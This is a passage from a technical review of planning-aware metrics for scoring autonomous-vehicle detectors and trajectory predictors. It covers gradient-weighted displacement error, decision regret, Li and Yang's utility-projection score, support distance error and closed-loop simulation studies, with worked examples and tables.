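
$$w_a=1+\frac{g_a}{\sum_{b}g_{b}}\qquad\text{or}\qquad w_a=1+\frac{e^{g_a}}{\sum_{b}e^{g_{b}}} .$$

Because of the leading 1, no weight falls below 1. A road user to whom the planning cost is not sensitive still counts as much as under plain ADE, so a predictor cannot improve its score by neglecting that road user.

The same floor limits how planning-aware the score can become. Suppose a scene has 20 road users, one with a sensitivity of 0.9 and 19 with zero. The left-hand rule gives the sensitive road user a weight of 2 and the others 1, which raises its share of the total from 5% to 9.5%. The right-hand rule gives weights of 1.11 and 1.05. Under either rule, the 19 road users that don't affect the plan contribute most of the average.

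### Two forecasts with equal displacement error

The main example is a small simulation in which an ego vehicle has to reach a goal without hitting another vehicle. The cost has four terms: distance to the goal, control effort, closeness to the other vehicle now, and closeness to its forecast position one step later. The expert demonstrations were 64 runs of GA3C-CADRL, a collision-avoidance policy trained by reinforcement learning.

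The learned weights, in the same order, were 1.21, 4.19, 0.37 and 0.35. Ivanovic and Pavone point out that the policy's training rewarded reaching the goal four times as heavily as it penalised collisions. The learned goal weight is 3.3 to 3.5 times each collision weight, which is a reasonable match, though the comparison is loose because the features measure different things.

They then set up a head-on encounter in which the ego vehicle must avoid the other vehicle, and compared two wrong forecasts. Both have an ADE of 0.075 and an FDE of 0.15. In one, the other vehicle veers into the ego vehicle's path, and the sensitivity is 0.90. In the other it steers away, and the sensitivity is 0.21. For the true future it is 0.57. For this test they used a third rule, which compares the forecast with the truth:

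$$w=1+\max(0,\;g_{\text{forecast}}-g_{\text{true}}).$$

This gives weights of 1.33 and 1.00, so the forecast that veers in scores 33% worse than the other. Ivanovic and Pavone call the difference 25%, which is correct only as a decrease from 1.33 to 1.00.

They also tested an encounter in which the other vehicle was unlikely to affect the plan. All sensitivities were close to zero, and the planning-informed errors matched the ordinary ones, as they should.

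The head-on result shows that sensitivity can separate two errors that ADE treats as equal, but it is doubtful that the heavier weight falls on the right one. If the forecast wrongly predicts that the other vehicle will veer in, the ego vehicle swerves earlier or wider than it needs to. If the forecast wrongly predicts that the other vehicle will steer clear, the ego vehicle may hold its course until a later forecast corrects the error. An unnecessary swerve can be dangerous when there is traffic alongside, but failing to avoid an oncoming vehicle is usually worse. This is the same kind of error as predicting that pedestrian A will stay on the kerb in the toy scene, and the formula gives it the minimum weight.

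Such errors have caused crashes in simulation. *Not All Errors Are Made Equal* (Nakamura, Tian and Bajcsy, 2024) describes a run in which the predictor expected a stopped truck to accelerate. The ego vehicle started to change lanes and collided.

The result also depends a good deal on the weighting rule. The table shows several rules applied to the same three sensitivities. The second and third rules are variations included for comparison.

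| Rule | Forecast veers in | Forecast steers away |
|---|---|---|
| $1+\max(0,\,g_{\text{forecast}}-g_{\text{true}})$ | 1.33 | 1.00 |
| $1+\lvert g_{\text{forecast}}-g_{\text{true}}\rvert$ | 1.33 | 1.36 |
| $1+g_{\text{true}}$ | 1.57 | 1.57 |
| Either of the two general rules | 2 | 2 |

The forecast that steers away scores slightly better when differences in both directions are counted. The two general rules do not distinguish between the forecasts, because the only other road user in the scene always accounts for 100% of the sensitivity.

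Another problem is that the sensitivities depend on the scale of the cost. Doubling all four cost weights would not change which drive has the lowest cost, so a planner that minimises the cost would behave the same. But the sensitivities would double, and the weight of 1.33 would become 1.66. PKL has a similar defect because it depends on the planner's confidence. Of the two general rules, scale affects the one with exponentials but not the left-hand one.

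### Results on nuScenes

For real traffic, Ivanovic and Pavone used a cost with six terms and learned the weights from 128 nuScenes training scenes. They supplied the true positions and true futures of the road users, so that the weights would not favour any detector or predictor. Two terms keep the ego vehicle near the lane centre and aligned with the lane, one draws it towards the place where the recorded drive ended, and one penalises control effort. The last two concern collisions:

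$$\theta_{\text{now}}\,\varphi\Bigl(\min_a\lVert x-y_a\rVert\Bigr)+\theta_{\text{future}}\,\varphi\Bigl(\min_a\sum_k p_k\min_{t}\lVert \hat x_{t}-\hat y^{(k)}_{t,a}\rVert\Bigr).$$

Here $x$ is the ego vehicle's position, $\hat x_t$ is its expected position at a later time $t$, and $p_k$ is the probability of the $k$-th forecast path. The second term uses the closest predicted approach over the next three seconds.

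To check the cost, they minimised it for each test scene and compared the resulting path with the human driver's. The largest error in a scene averaged 0.63 m along one axis and 0.70 m along the other without the forecast term, and 0.59 m and 0.66 m with it. The cost reproduces ordinary driving fairly well, but forecasts improve the match by only about 4 cm. The weights are consistent with this, since $\theta_{\text{future}}$ is 0.241, about fifty times smaller than $\theta_{\text{now}}$ at 11.865. People certainly anticipate when they drive, but forecasts probably add little here because the current positions in routine traffic already reveal most of what a driver responds to.

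For detection, they first added random noise to road users' true positions, and the average sensitivity rose roughly in line with the noise. They then rescored the Megvii detector, dividing the distance tolerance used to match detections in average precision by $1+g_a$, where $g_a$ is the road user's sensitivity. For a road user with a sensitivity of 1, a 2 m tolerance becomes 1 m. The detector's average precision fell, and they take this as a sign that the detector makes errors likely to affect planning.

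That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because dividing a tolerance by a number greater than 1 makes the test stricter. Average precision would tend to fall for any detector with imperfect positions, even if its errors had nothing to do with planning. Tightening the same number of tolerances at random would have been a useful comparison.

The rescaling also does little about the errors that Ivanovic and Pavone found to be the most sensitive, which were phantoms immediately next to the ego vehicle. The stricter test changes the count only for detections that roughly match a real object. At any tolerance, a phantom with no real object near it is a false positive and an object that the detector misses entirely is a miss. The sensitivities did identify nearby phantoms, though, as PKL had when Philion and colleagues tested the same detector.

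Ivanovic and Pavone grouped the forecasting errors of Trajectron++, a leading predictor at the time, by planning sensitivity. Its most likely forecasts were most accurate for the vehicles with the most influence on the plan. For pedestrians, its full probability distributions were about equally accurate at low and high sensitivity, and less accurate in between. They find these results encouraging, but the vehicle result may reflect traffic conditions as much as the predictor's quality, because vehicles close to the ego vehicle are often queueing or following it, and slow, steady movement is easy to forecast.

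The individual scenes are more persuasive. The planning cost was highly sensitive to a pedestrian crossing illegally, a merging vehicle and people about to step onto a crossing, all of which made the ego vehicle slow down, stop or turn. The road users nearest to the ego vehicle were often people on the pavement who had no effect on its driving.

None of these experiments compared how well a car drove with different detectors or predictors. They therefore do not establish the paper's claim to give a better estimate of closed-loop performance, meaning how the system drives when its actions change what happens next.

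### Where the slope misleads

A gradient describes how the planning cost changes when a forecast moves slightly. It can be a poor guide to whether a road user matters, as the Gaussian collision term shows. The table uses the 2 m bump from the parked-car example, with a weight of 1. Distance is measured from the road user's forecast position to the ego vehicle's expected position at the same moment.

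| Distance | Collision cost | Sensitivity (per metre) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.5 m | 0.97 | 0.12 |
| 2 m | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| 4 m | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 6 m | 0.01 | 0.02 |

If the predictor places pedestrian A exactly where the ego vehicle will be, the planning cost is at its peak and its slope is zero, so by sensitivity alone A matters less than someone 6 m away. Exact overlap is rare, but sensitivity is also lower at half a metre, which is still a collision, than at 4 m. Any smooth cost function that peaks at the ego vehicle's position has this flaw, because it flattens near the peak.

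Later planners also use a Gaussian function. The planner in *DTPP* (2023), which learns its cost weights, applies one to the distances between the ego vehicle and other road users. The size of the learned weight also affects a forecast's sensitivity. With a Gaussian width of 2 m, the nuScenes weight of 0.241 would limit that sensitivity to 0.07, so the rule from the head-on test could never set the forecast's weight above 1.07.

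Even when the cost has no flat top, its slope can rank errors in the wrong order. Li and Yang give an example in which the cost is $1/d$, where $d$ is the distance to an object. A detector reports one object at 0.9 m when it is really at 1 m, and another at 2.5 m when it is really at 2 m. Multiplying the magnitude of the slope at the true distance by the size of the error gives 0.100 for the first and 0.125 for the second, but the actual changes in cost are 0.111 and 0.100.

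Their example is not quite fair to the proposal, since Ivanovic and Pavone take the gradient at the forecast position, which gives 0.123 and 0.080, in the right order. But that version ranks other errors wrongly. If an object is really 1 m away, reporting it at 3 m changes the cost by 0.67, and reporting it at 0.7 m changes it by 0.43. The slopes at the reported positions give estimates of 0.22 and 0.61 for these changes, so, as in the head-on encounter, the error that makes a road user look harmless gets the lower score.

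Another problem is that the minimum in the nuScenes cost makes each collision term depend only on the closest road user, so no other road user receives any gradient from it. Suppose two pedestrians are crossing together and their expected closest approaches are 3.0 m and 3.1 m. With the 2 m bump, the first has a sensitivity of 0.24 and the second has none, although the ego vehicle must avoid both. Likewise, a cyclist who will pass at 2.5 m can have no sensitivity because someone is standing on the pavement 2 m from the car's path. Different road users may be closest at different moments of a drive, which spreads the sensitivity somewhat. Replacing the minimum with a sum over road users would remove the problem, but the cost would then grow with the size of the crowd.

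McAllister and colleagues argue that local sensitivity is a poor guide to relevance when the gradient is noisy or changes sharply across the range of possible forecasts. Training with gradient-based weights still reduced collisions in their experiments. Li and Yang conclude that the method reflects the severity of an error only when the error is small and affects a differentiable part of the cost. They also classify the score as planner-dependent because it changes with the cost function and its weights.

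### Measuring influence without a gradient

A more direct way to find out whether a road user matters is to change how the planner treats that road user and see how the plan changes. *Agent Prioritization for Autonomous Navigation* (2019) did this before the gradient proposal, to decide which road users' motion to predict with the car's most compute-intensive models. Its main method records how much each road user's constraint shifts the plan during optimisation. For a planner whose workings are hidden, it suggests planning several times, with these models applied to different sets of road users, and comparing the results.

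Large changes of this kind avoid the problem of the Gaussian's flat top. Deleting pedestrian A lowers the collision cost from 1.00 to 0, however flat the slope is. But deletion fails on the pair of pedestrians, because each looks unimportant when tested alone. Removing the nearer one lowers the cost by only 0.02, since the other is almost as close, and removing the farther one changes nothing. Repeated planning is also slower than computing a gradient, and it makes the scores depend on one planner again, which Ivanovic and Pavone wanted to avoid.

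*Importance is in your attention* (2022) instead estimates each road user's importance from the attention weights of a neural network that forecasts the paths of the ego vehicle and other road users together. These weights control how much information about each road user enters the ego vehicle's forecast. In tests on nuPlan, another driving dataset, they ranked road users effectively by their impact on the ego vehicle's plan. The method needs no cost function or repeated planning, but its ranking depends on what one network has learned.

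None of these methods has replaced displacement error as the standard score. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (Wang, Lavoie and colleagues, 2025), a survey co-written by Ivanovic and Pavone, still describes benchmarks that test predictors in isolation from the planner. *Measuring What Matters* (Da, Isele and colleagues, 2025) also finds that evaluation relies mainly on ADE and FDE. Its alternative score uses a classifier to estimate how critical a scene is, then gives more weight to the variety of the forecasts in critical scenes and to their accuracy in simple ones. This avoids the problems with gradients, but because the weights apply to the whole scene, the score cannot give an error about pedestrian A more weight than an equal error about car C.

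## Telling a changed plan from a worse plan

An error can change the ego vehicle's plan a great deal without making it much worse. In the toy scene, failing to detect pedestrian A changes the braking from 2 m/s² to 0, and detecting a phantom pedestrian at the same spot on a clear road changes it from 0 to 2 m/s². PKL, which compares the planner's output from true and from reported detections, gives the two errors the same score. To distinguish them, a score has to include how bad each plan would be in the real situation.

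### Decision regret

Let $s$ be the true situation and $\hat s$ the situation as the detector or predictor reports it. Write $\pi(\cdot)$ for the plan that the planner chooses and $c(u,s)$ for the cost of plan $u$ in situation $s$. Decision regret is the extra cost, in the true situation, of having planned on faulty information:

$$R(\hat s,s)=c\bigl(\pi(\hat s),s\bigr)-c\bigl(\pi(s),s\bigr).$$

Suppose that hitting a pedestrian carries a penalty of 100 and stopping carries a penalty of 5. If the detector misses pedestrian A, the car drives on and hits A. Stopping would have reduced the penalty from 100 to 5, so the regret is 95. If the detector reports a phantom, the car stops when driving on would have carried no penalty, so the regret is 5. Missing car C doesn't change the plan, so the regret is zero.

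These figures are for a car that sticks to its first plan. If the car replanned, the penalty for a one-frame miss would usually be far below 95.

Nakamura and colleagues applied the idea to forecasts. They ran 96 simulated driving scenarios of 20 seconds each and selected the 20 with the highest regret and the 20 with the highest displacement error. The two sets overlapped by only 35%. In one scenario with high displacement error but low regret, the predictor kept expecting a distant vehicle to change lanes, but this mistake made no difference to the ego vehicle. Retraining part of the predictor on 20 high-regret scenarios cut the collision cost in new high-regret scenarios from 10.8 to 3.8, compared with 7.2 after retraining on 20 random scenarios. The size of the benefit is uncertain because there were only three high-regret test scenarios.

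Regret is never negative if the planner always picks the plan with the lowest loss. Real planners don't always do this, and better information can lead them to a worse plan. Cong and Luong measured how much a higher image resolution changed a downstream loss. This equals the change in regret, because the loss of the plan made from correct information is the same at both resolutions and cancels. Across four driving datasets and several planners and controllers, the higher resolution made the outcome worse in 34–62% of the cases where it changed the loss at all. In one frame, the higher resolution detected a bus that the lower resolution had missed, but the estimated position wrongly put the bus in the car's path, and the controller braked hard unnecessarily.

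### Planning as a choice between expected utilities

Li and Yang give the most developed theory of how a perception error affects the planner's choice. They use utility, which is cost with the sign reversed, so minimising expected cost becomes maximising expected utility. With $U(s,a)$ for the utility of action $a$ in situation $s$ and $q(s)$ for the probability of that situation, the planner chooses

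$$a^*=\arg\max_a\sum_s q(s)\,U(s,a).$$

The sum multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds the results, so it is an inner product, written $\langle q,U_a\rangle$, of a vector of probabilities and a vector of utilities. For continuous positions, the sum becomes an integral and the vectors become functions in a Hilbert space, where they still have lengths and angles. The result holds for common probability distributions such as the Gaussian and the uniform, and a narrow distribution can stand in for a single reported position.

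Let $a^*$ now be the best action given the true probabilities $p$, and let $b$ be an alternative. The planner ranks $a^*$ above $b$ when $\langle q,\Delta U\rangle$ is positive, where $\Delta U=U_{a^*}-U_b$. The perception error $q-p$ changes this inner product by $\langle q-p,\Delta U\rangle$, so only the component of the error parallel to $\Delta U$ contributes. Li and Yang call this component the planning-critical error and the perpendicular component the planning-invariant error.

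In the paper's example, a car 2 m wide drives down the middle of a road 6 m wide, with a cone ahead. The car can go on, which has a utility of −10 if it hits the cone and 0 otherwise, or brake hard, which always has a utility of −5. The cone is at the left edge of the road, but the detector places it in front of the car. If the road is divided into strips 1 m wide, the cone's position and the utility of each action can be written as vectors with six entries.

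| Strip (metres from the middle) | −3 to −2 | −2 to −1 | −1 to 0 | 0 to 1 | 1 to 2 | 2 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True probability $p$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reported probability $q$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Error $q-p$ | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Utility of going on | 0 | 0 | −10 | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| Utility of braking | −5 | −5 | −5 | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| Difference $\Delta U$ | 5 | 5 | −5 | −5 | 5 | 5 |
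| Planning-critical part | −1/3 | −1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | −1/3 | −1/3 |
| Planning-invariant part | −2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | −1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

With the true probabilities, the preference for going on is 5. With the reported ones it is −5, so the car brakes. The change is −10. To find the critical part, project the error onto $\Delta U$:

$$\frac{\langle q-p,\Delta U\rangle}{\lVert\Delta U\rVert^2}\,\Delta U=\frac{-10}{150}\,\Delta U .$$

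Multiplying the invariant part by $\Delta U$ entry by entry and adding the products gives zero, so this part of the error does not affect the choice.

The size of an error in metres matters little here. If the detector moved the cone 5 m, from the left edge to the right edge, the whole error would be planning-invariant, but moving a cone 1 m, from the fifth strip to the fourth, would again change the preference by −10.

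In the table, the critical part accounts for a third of the error's squared length, but this share is a poor measure of severity. If the detector were just as wrong about the cone's position, but both the detected and true positions were given to within a strip 10 cm wide, the share would fall to about 3%, while the preference would still change by −10. The split also depends on which two actions are compared. An error that does not affect the choice between going on and braking may still determine whether the car should swerve left.

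PKL would penalise some critical errors even though they strengthen the planner's preference for the right action. In a second example, the cone is somewhere in the middle 3 m of the road, so the car would have a two-thirds chance of hitting it, and braking is better by 1.67. If the detector wrongly places the cone in the middle metre, the planner calculates that braking is better by 5.

### The score that follows from it

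To score a real detector, Li and Yang run the planner once on the true scene and once on the reported scene, then pool the candidate trajectories from both runs. They estimate each candidate's expected utilities by sampling possible situations. The score is the largest drop in preference for the truly best action relative to any candidate. They report it as a negative number, but this report omits the minus sign.

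This is not the same as regret, as the toy scene shows.

| Error | Change in braking | Decision regret | Li and Yang's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian A missed | 2 m/s² | 95 | 100 |
| Phantom pedestrian on a clear road | 2 m/s² | 5 | 100 |
| Car C missed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The preference for stopping falls from 95 to −5 when the detector misses A, and the preference for driving on falls from 5 to −95 when it reports a phantom, so both drops are 100. With two actions, whenever the error changes the choice, the score is the regret plus the benefit that the planner wrongly expected from its choice. That sum is 95 + 5 for the missed pedestrian and 5 + 95 for the phantom. So although Li and Yang developed the score to reflect consequences, it is the same for both errors, as PKL is. The score is still an upper bound on regret if the planner maximises the same utility, because the wrongly expected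 benefit is then never negative.

Their score can also be high when regret is zero. In one of their synthetic scenes, two phantom vehicles stood on either side of the lane, and the car drove straight between them, as it would have done without them. PKL was only 0.25, while their score was 61.7. They regard this as a serious error that PKL missed. The error caused no harm or delay, so the reason to count it must be that a similar error could change the decision in a slightly different scene. A developer could reasonably want to know that, but the score measures how much the error disturbed the planner's reasoning, not how much harm or delay it caused.

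### When the change in behaviour misleads

Li and Yang claim that the link between how much an error changes the car's behaviour and how bad the consequence is is weak, and often negative. In one of their examples, a phantom cone may force the car into a long detour, which is a nuisance. An error in a real cone's position may cause only a slight detour, but the result is much worse because the car hits the cone. In another example, the car could pass an obstacle equally well on either side, so an error that sends it left instead of right changes the path considerably but does no harm.

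An example from their road tests is more persuasive because it came from a real detector. The car was moving slowly behind another vehicle and braking gently when a phantom vehicle appeared directly ahead. The car was already slowing down, so its planned positions barely changed, and PKL was 0.80. But the planned jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, rose from 0.7 to 76 m/s³, far above the usual comfort limit of around 1. Their score was 115. A version of PKL that compared planned accelerations instead of positions might have caught this error, so the example is stronger evidence against comparing positions than against comparing plans.

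The cases show that the size of a plan change doesn't always match the severity of its consequences, but not how often such mismatches occur. Schreier and colleagues found a correlation of 0.78 between plan change and driving score, which isn't weak, but averaging over many routes could hide large mismatches in individual scenes.

### Experiments with a road-tested planner

Most of Li and Yang's experiments used the company planner, which averaged 111 miles between human interventions in city tests. Li and Yang compared their score with PKL, NDS and SDE-APD, a distance-based score explained in the next part.

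They first added artificial errors to the true objects in 1,000 five-second recordings. All four scores got worse with phantom objects, missed objects, and errors in position, heading, speed and size. But NDS stopped changing once some errors, such as velocity errors, became large, and SDE-APD was already close to its limit when speed errors exceeded 1 m/s. PKL and Li and Yang's score kept changing across the whole range.

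Another test compared the harm from missing an obstacle at different distances. The ego vehicle drove at 14 m/s towards a stationary vehicle that the detector missed. One version of the planner braked gently for comfort and needed about 30 m to stop, and another braked harder and needed about 20 m. By PKL and SDE-APD, the worst misses were the missed obstacles closest to the car. For the gentler planner, Li and Yang's score was highest when the obstacle was 30 m away. At 20 or 25 m, the car would have hit the obstacle even if the detector had found it, but at 30 m a correct detection would have been just enough to prevent the collision.

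The result comes from comparing each plan with the best one available, and no score based on distance alone would produce it. It also depends on how the utility function scores unavoidable collisions. A car that needs 30 m to stop from 14 m/s can still brake to about 8 m/s within 20 m, which removes two thirds of its kinetic energy. If the utility function rewarded slower impacts enough, the miss at 20 m would be serious too.

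On real detections, the scores mostly agreed about which detector was best. They disagreed about one detector, which estimated velocities poorly because it used a single lidar sweep. SDE-APD ranked it above an older design (0.852 against 0.843), while NDS, PKL, and Li and Yang's score ranked it below.

The ten drivers sided with Li and Yang's score over PKL 61% of the time, over SDE-APD 66% of the time, and over NDS 82% of the time. The last figure is close to the 79% that Philion and colleagues found when they compared PKL with NDS, so most of the improvement over NDS may come from using a planner at all. None of these tests measured whether a car with a better score drives better. Schreier and colleagues did measure this, and NDS performed well in their experiments, which weakens the case against it.

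### Support distance error

A score can take the ego vehicle's position into account without running a planner. *Revisiting 3D Object Detection From an Egocentric Perspective* (Deng, Qi and colleagues, 2021) proposed the support distance error (SDE), which measures the detector's error in the distance from the ego vehicle to an object's nearest edge.

Draw one line through the centre of the ego vehicle along its heading, and another at right angles to it. The lateral distance of an object is the shortest distance from its boundary $B$ to the first line, and the longitudinal distance is the shortest distance to the second. For either line $\ell$,

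$$\text{SD}_\ell(B)=\min_{z\in B} d(z,\ell),\qquad \text{SDE}=\max_{\ell}\bigl|\text{SD}_\ell(B_{\text{true}})-\text{SD}_\ell(B_{\text{reported}})\bigr| .$$

If the side of a parked van is 1.5 m from the ego vehicle's centre line and the detector puts it at 1.2 m, the lateral error is 0.3 m. To measure the error at later moments, Deng and colleagues move the reported shape along the object's true path and measure from the ego vehicle's later position.

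One experiment compared SDE with the usual measure of overlap between boxes, the shared area divided by the combined area. The ego vehicle's box was enlarged by 80%, and any object touching it counted as a "collision". The mean overlap was 0.903 when the true and detected shapes both gave a collision and 0.904 when only one did, so overlap did not separate correct from incorrect collision reports. The mean SDE was 11 cm in the first group and 16 cm in the second.

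SDE applies only to objects that the detector has found, so on its own it ignores missed objects and false detections. Deng and colleagues therefore built it into average precision, counting a detection as correct if its SDE is below 20 cm. Their SDE-APD metric also weights each object by the inverse cube of its distance, so an object at 5 m counts eight times as much as one at 10 m. On SDE-APD, PointPillars, a light and simple detector, scored slightly higher than the more elaborate PV-RCNN (0.817 against 0.808), although it scored well below PV-RCNN on ordinary average precision (0.720 against 0.797).

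Li and Yang object that nothing justifies the inverse cube, and that the weighting treats objects in front and behind alike. Some evidence does support weighting by distance. When Schreier and colleagues weighted average precision by inverse distance (not its cube), its correlation with collisions rose from 0.903 to 0.955, the highest they reported, but its correlation with the overall driving score fell.

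SDE also leaves out the object's speed, because it uses the true motion for later moments. Its final score discards the sign of the error, so it doesn't distinguish a box that sticks out too far towards the car, which may cause unnecessary braking, from one that leaves part of the object uncovered, which may cause a collision.

Later geometric scores repair some of this. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) matches objects by their corners and leaves out those hidden from view. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, use separate measures for misses and phantoms. For a miss, they take the hardest braking the car would have needed at any moment to avoid the object. For a phantom, they multiply the average braking it would demand by how long it lasts, which gives the speed lost.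 With their reaction time of 0.3 s, missing pedestrian A requires

$$\frac{10^2}{2\,(25-10\cdot 0.3)}=2.3\ \text{m/s}^2 ,$$

and a phantom in the same place that lasts half a second costs about 1.1 m/s. On two public datasets, 65–93% of errors fell below the thresholds they chose for a critical error.

Such figures are easy to interpret and can be computed without a planner. But one is an acceleration and the other a loss of speed, and geometry alone can't determine how much lost speed is as bad as one emergency stop. Kaul and colleagues recommend using their measures to find errors worth examining, not to replace tests in which the car drives.

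### A utility function worth trusting

Regret puts misses and phantoms on one scale, so it depends on the penalties someone chooses. The toy example's penalties, 100 for hitting a pedestrian and 5 for stopping, are a bad choice because they make 19 unnecessary stops count as much as one missed pedestrian.

Published reward functions have also penalized collisions too little. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, examined nine from research on reinforcement learning for driving. Seven gave a higher total reward for driving halfway to the destination and crashing than for staying parked. Even the strictest of the nine would have accepted about 2,000 times as many crashes as a rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17. Knox and colleagues found that researchers usually adjusted the rewards until the car drove acceptably. These were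 research projects, so a company's planner should have a better cost function.

Good driving is still weak evidence that the planner's costs are right. A planner choosing between certainly hitting someone and stopping will stop whether it assigns the collision a cost of a thousand or a million. But the average regret of a detector that sometimes misses people would be about a thousand times larger at the higher cost. Cong and Luong found a smaller effect of this kind in their braking tests. Too little braking accounted for 60% of the harm from higher resolution under their standard rule, but 23% once they allowed for the vehicle ahead also braking.

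The same cost may also mean different things in different scenes. Nakamura and colleagues calculated nearly the same regret for the crash with the stopped truck (11.4) as for a hard swerve at a junction (11.7). They propose converting rewards into probabilities over the available plans, using the exponential rule that Levine and Koltun applied to drivers' costs. Regret is then the probability of the best plan minus that of the plan the car took, which gives 0.56 for the crash and 0.34 for the swerve. This version also works for planners that output probabilities and have no explicit reward. The two versions agreed on 95% of the worst 20 scenarios, so the change made little difference to which ones they selected. The exponentials also make the result depend on the scale of the reward.

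### The plan the car did not take

Regret also requires the outcome of a plan that the car never carried out, and a recording contains only what actually happened. Nakamura and colleagues keep everyone else's recorded movements fixed and ask which plan would have been best given those movements. This works well if the others would have moved the same way whatever the car did. But suppose the car pushes into a gap and the driver behind brakes to let it in. The merge looks safe in hindsight because the recording includes the braking, so the regret doesn't reflect the risk that the car took. Simulation can supply other drivers' reactions to each plan, to the extent that its simulated drivers are realistic.

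Regret calculated for a single decision may therefore be a poor guide to how a whole drive turns out. Cong and Luong examined 70 cases in which higher resolution changed the safety outcome over eight simulated seconds. The single-step calculation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 57% of them (95% interval 41–73%), so it may have done no better than chance.

A car on the road has no access to the true situation either. *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (Antonante, Veer and colleagues, 2023) starts from signs that something is wrong, such as a radar detection with no match in the camera image. The method constructs plausible versions of the real scene and estimates the probability that the current plan is risky in those, given that it looks safe in the scene as perceived. On 100 simulated failures, its F1 score was twice that of the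 best alternative. The method estimates only danger, so it would assign little risk to a needless stop for a phantom obstacle, although the regret of that stop is 5.

*Not All Uncertainty Matters* (2026) also samples plausible scenes, but uses them to estimate how much the planning cost would fall if the true scene were known. If every scene leads to the same plan, the reduction is zero, however uncertain the detections are.

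## Whether forecast scores predict how well the car drives

Displacement error, PKL and regret all score a forecast or a plan at a single moment. A predictor is useful if the car drives well over many moments, when each action changes the situation the car faces next. Researchers can test this with closed-loop evaluation, by connecting several predictors in turn to the same planner and letting each pair drive in simulation. Scoring forecasts on recordings is open-loop evaluation, because the system's outputs don't affect what happens next.

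### How a predictor changes the traffic it must predict

In a hypothetical example, the ego vehicle is planning to move into the next lane, where driver D is approaching from behind at 10 m/s. One predictor forecasts that D will keep this speed, so the planner waits, D drives past, and the forecast is correct. A second predictor forecasts that D will brake gently, at 1 m/s², to leave a gap. The planner starts the lane change, D sees the ego vehicle moving over and brakes, and this forecast is also correct.

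On a recording in which a human driver waited and D drove past, the first predictor has no error. The second places D 4.5 m too far back after three seconds, with an ADE of 1.5 m. The recording can't show that D would have braked for a car pulling out. Conversely, a predictor that does well on recordings of calm human driving may do badly once its mistakes make the ego vehicle brake and hesitate, and the drivers behind respond.

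Wu, Phong and colleagues (2023), in *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, named this difference between recorded traffic and the traffic that a given predictor brings about the *dynamics gap*. Write $M$ for the predictor, $\pi$ for the planner, $x$ for past observations and $y$ for the true future. The error on recorded data $D$ and the error while driving are

$$\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim D}\,\lVert M(x)-y\rVert\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim D_{\pi,M}}\,\lVert M(x)-y\rVert .$$

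In the second expression, the predictor affects both the forecast and the distribution of traffic $D_{\pi,M}$ that the forecast has to match.

### Eight predictors in simulated traffic

Wu and colleagues connected eight predictors to two planners in SUMMIT, a simulator of crowded city traffic. The predictors ranged from constant velocity, which assumes every road user keeps the same speed and heading, to neural networks such as HiVT and LaneGCN that use the map. Two more networks ran too slowly to be used for driving.

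The simpler planner, RVO, treats the forecast paths as certain and needs one set of forecasts per step. The other, DESPOT, searches through many possible futures, allows for uncertainty and other road users' reactions, and needs hundreds of forecasts before it can act. Both controlled only the ego vehicle's speed along a given path.

Each experiment tested every predictor in 50 scenarios with randomly placed pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles. The driving score averaged measures of how rarely the ego vehicle came within 1 m of another road user, how fast it drove and how smoothly it drove. With DESPOT, the car rarely hit anything, so counting actual collisions would have shown little. The recorded data also came from SUMMIT, so a difference between real and simulated traffic can't explain the results.

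The table gives the correlation between forecast error and driving score. If larger errors mean worse driving, it should be strongly negative.

| Forecast error | RVO | DESPOT |
|---|---|---|
| ADE on recorded data | 0.00 | +0.65 |
| minADE on recorded data | −0.70 | +0.20 |
| ADE while driving | −0.61 | −0.31 |
| The same, only road users observed in full | −0.39 | −0.47 |
| The same, only the nearest of these | −0.77 | −0.51 |

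ADE on recorded data was not a useful guide to how well the car drove with either planner, and with DESPOT the car tended to drive better when the predictor was less accurate. From the first row to the last, the correlation improves by 0.77 for RVO and 1.16 for DESPOT. Most of this, 0.61 and 0.96, comes from measuring the error while the car drives. Counting only the nearest road users, a crude way of choosing those who may affect the plan, adds 0.38 for RVO and only 0.04 for DESPOT.

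Each correlation was computed from only eight predictors, so it must be stronger than about 0.71 to differ significantly from zero at the usual 5% level. Only the −0.77 correlation meets that threshold. For RVO, minADE on recordings also predicted driving performance slightly better than ADE measured while driving, so the evidence for the dynamics gap depends heavily on DESPOT.

The direction of cause is also uncertain. Lower forecast error may improve driving, but smooth driving may also lower the error by making the surrounding traffic easier to forecast. Measuring the error while the car drives requires running a closed-loop simulation, which already shows how well the car drove. The measure is therefore more useful for diagnosing a bad drive than for avoiding closed-loop tests.

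The simulated car also had perfect detections. Wu and colleagues discuss PKL and control-aware training as earlier attempts to account for the driving task, but they tested neither. It is therefore still unknown whether a planning-aware score on recorded data would have ranked the eight predictors better than ADE did.

### Forecasts that arrive too late

SUMMIT can pause while the DESPOT planner runs, which let Wu and colleagues vary the planner's time budget. The planner had about 33 ms per step at 30 Hz, the real-time setting, about 333 ms at 3 Hz, and about 1 second at 1 Hz. The table shows the driving scores.

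| Predictor | Time per forecast | 30 Hz | 3 Hz | 1 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 1 ms | 0.753 | 0.771 | 0.761 |
| Constant acceleration | 1 ms | 0.739 | 0.774 | 0.779 |
| LSTM | 10 ms | 0.644 | 0.753 | 0.766 |
| Social LSTM | 14 ms | 0.649 | 0.715 | 0.733 |
| HiVT | 24 ms | 0.616 | 0.730 | 0.753 |
| LaneGCN | 24 ms | 0.637 | 0.711 | 0.742 |
| Nearest neighbour (KNN) | 224 ms | 0.526 | 0.648 | 0.692 |
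| Social KNN | 248 ms | 0.530 | 0.633 | 0.677 |

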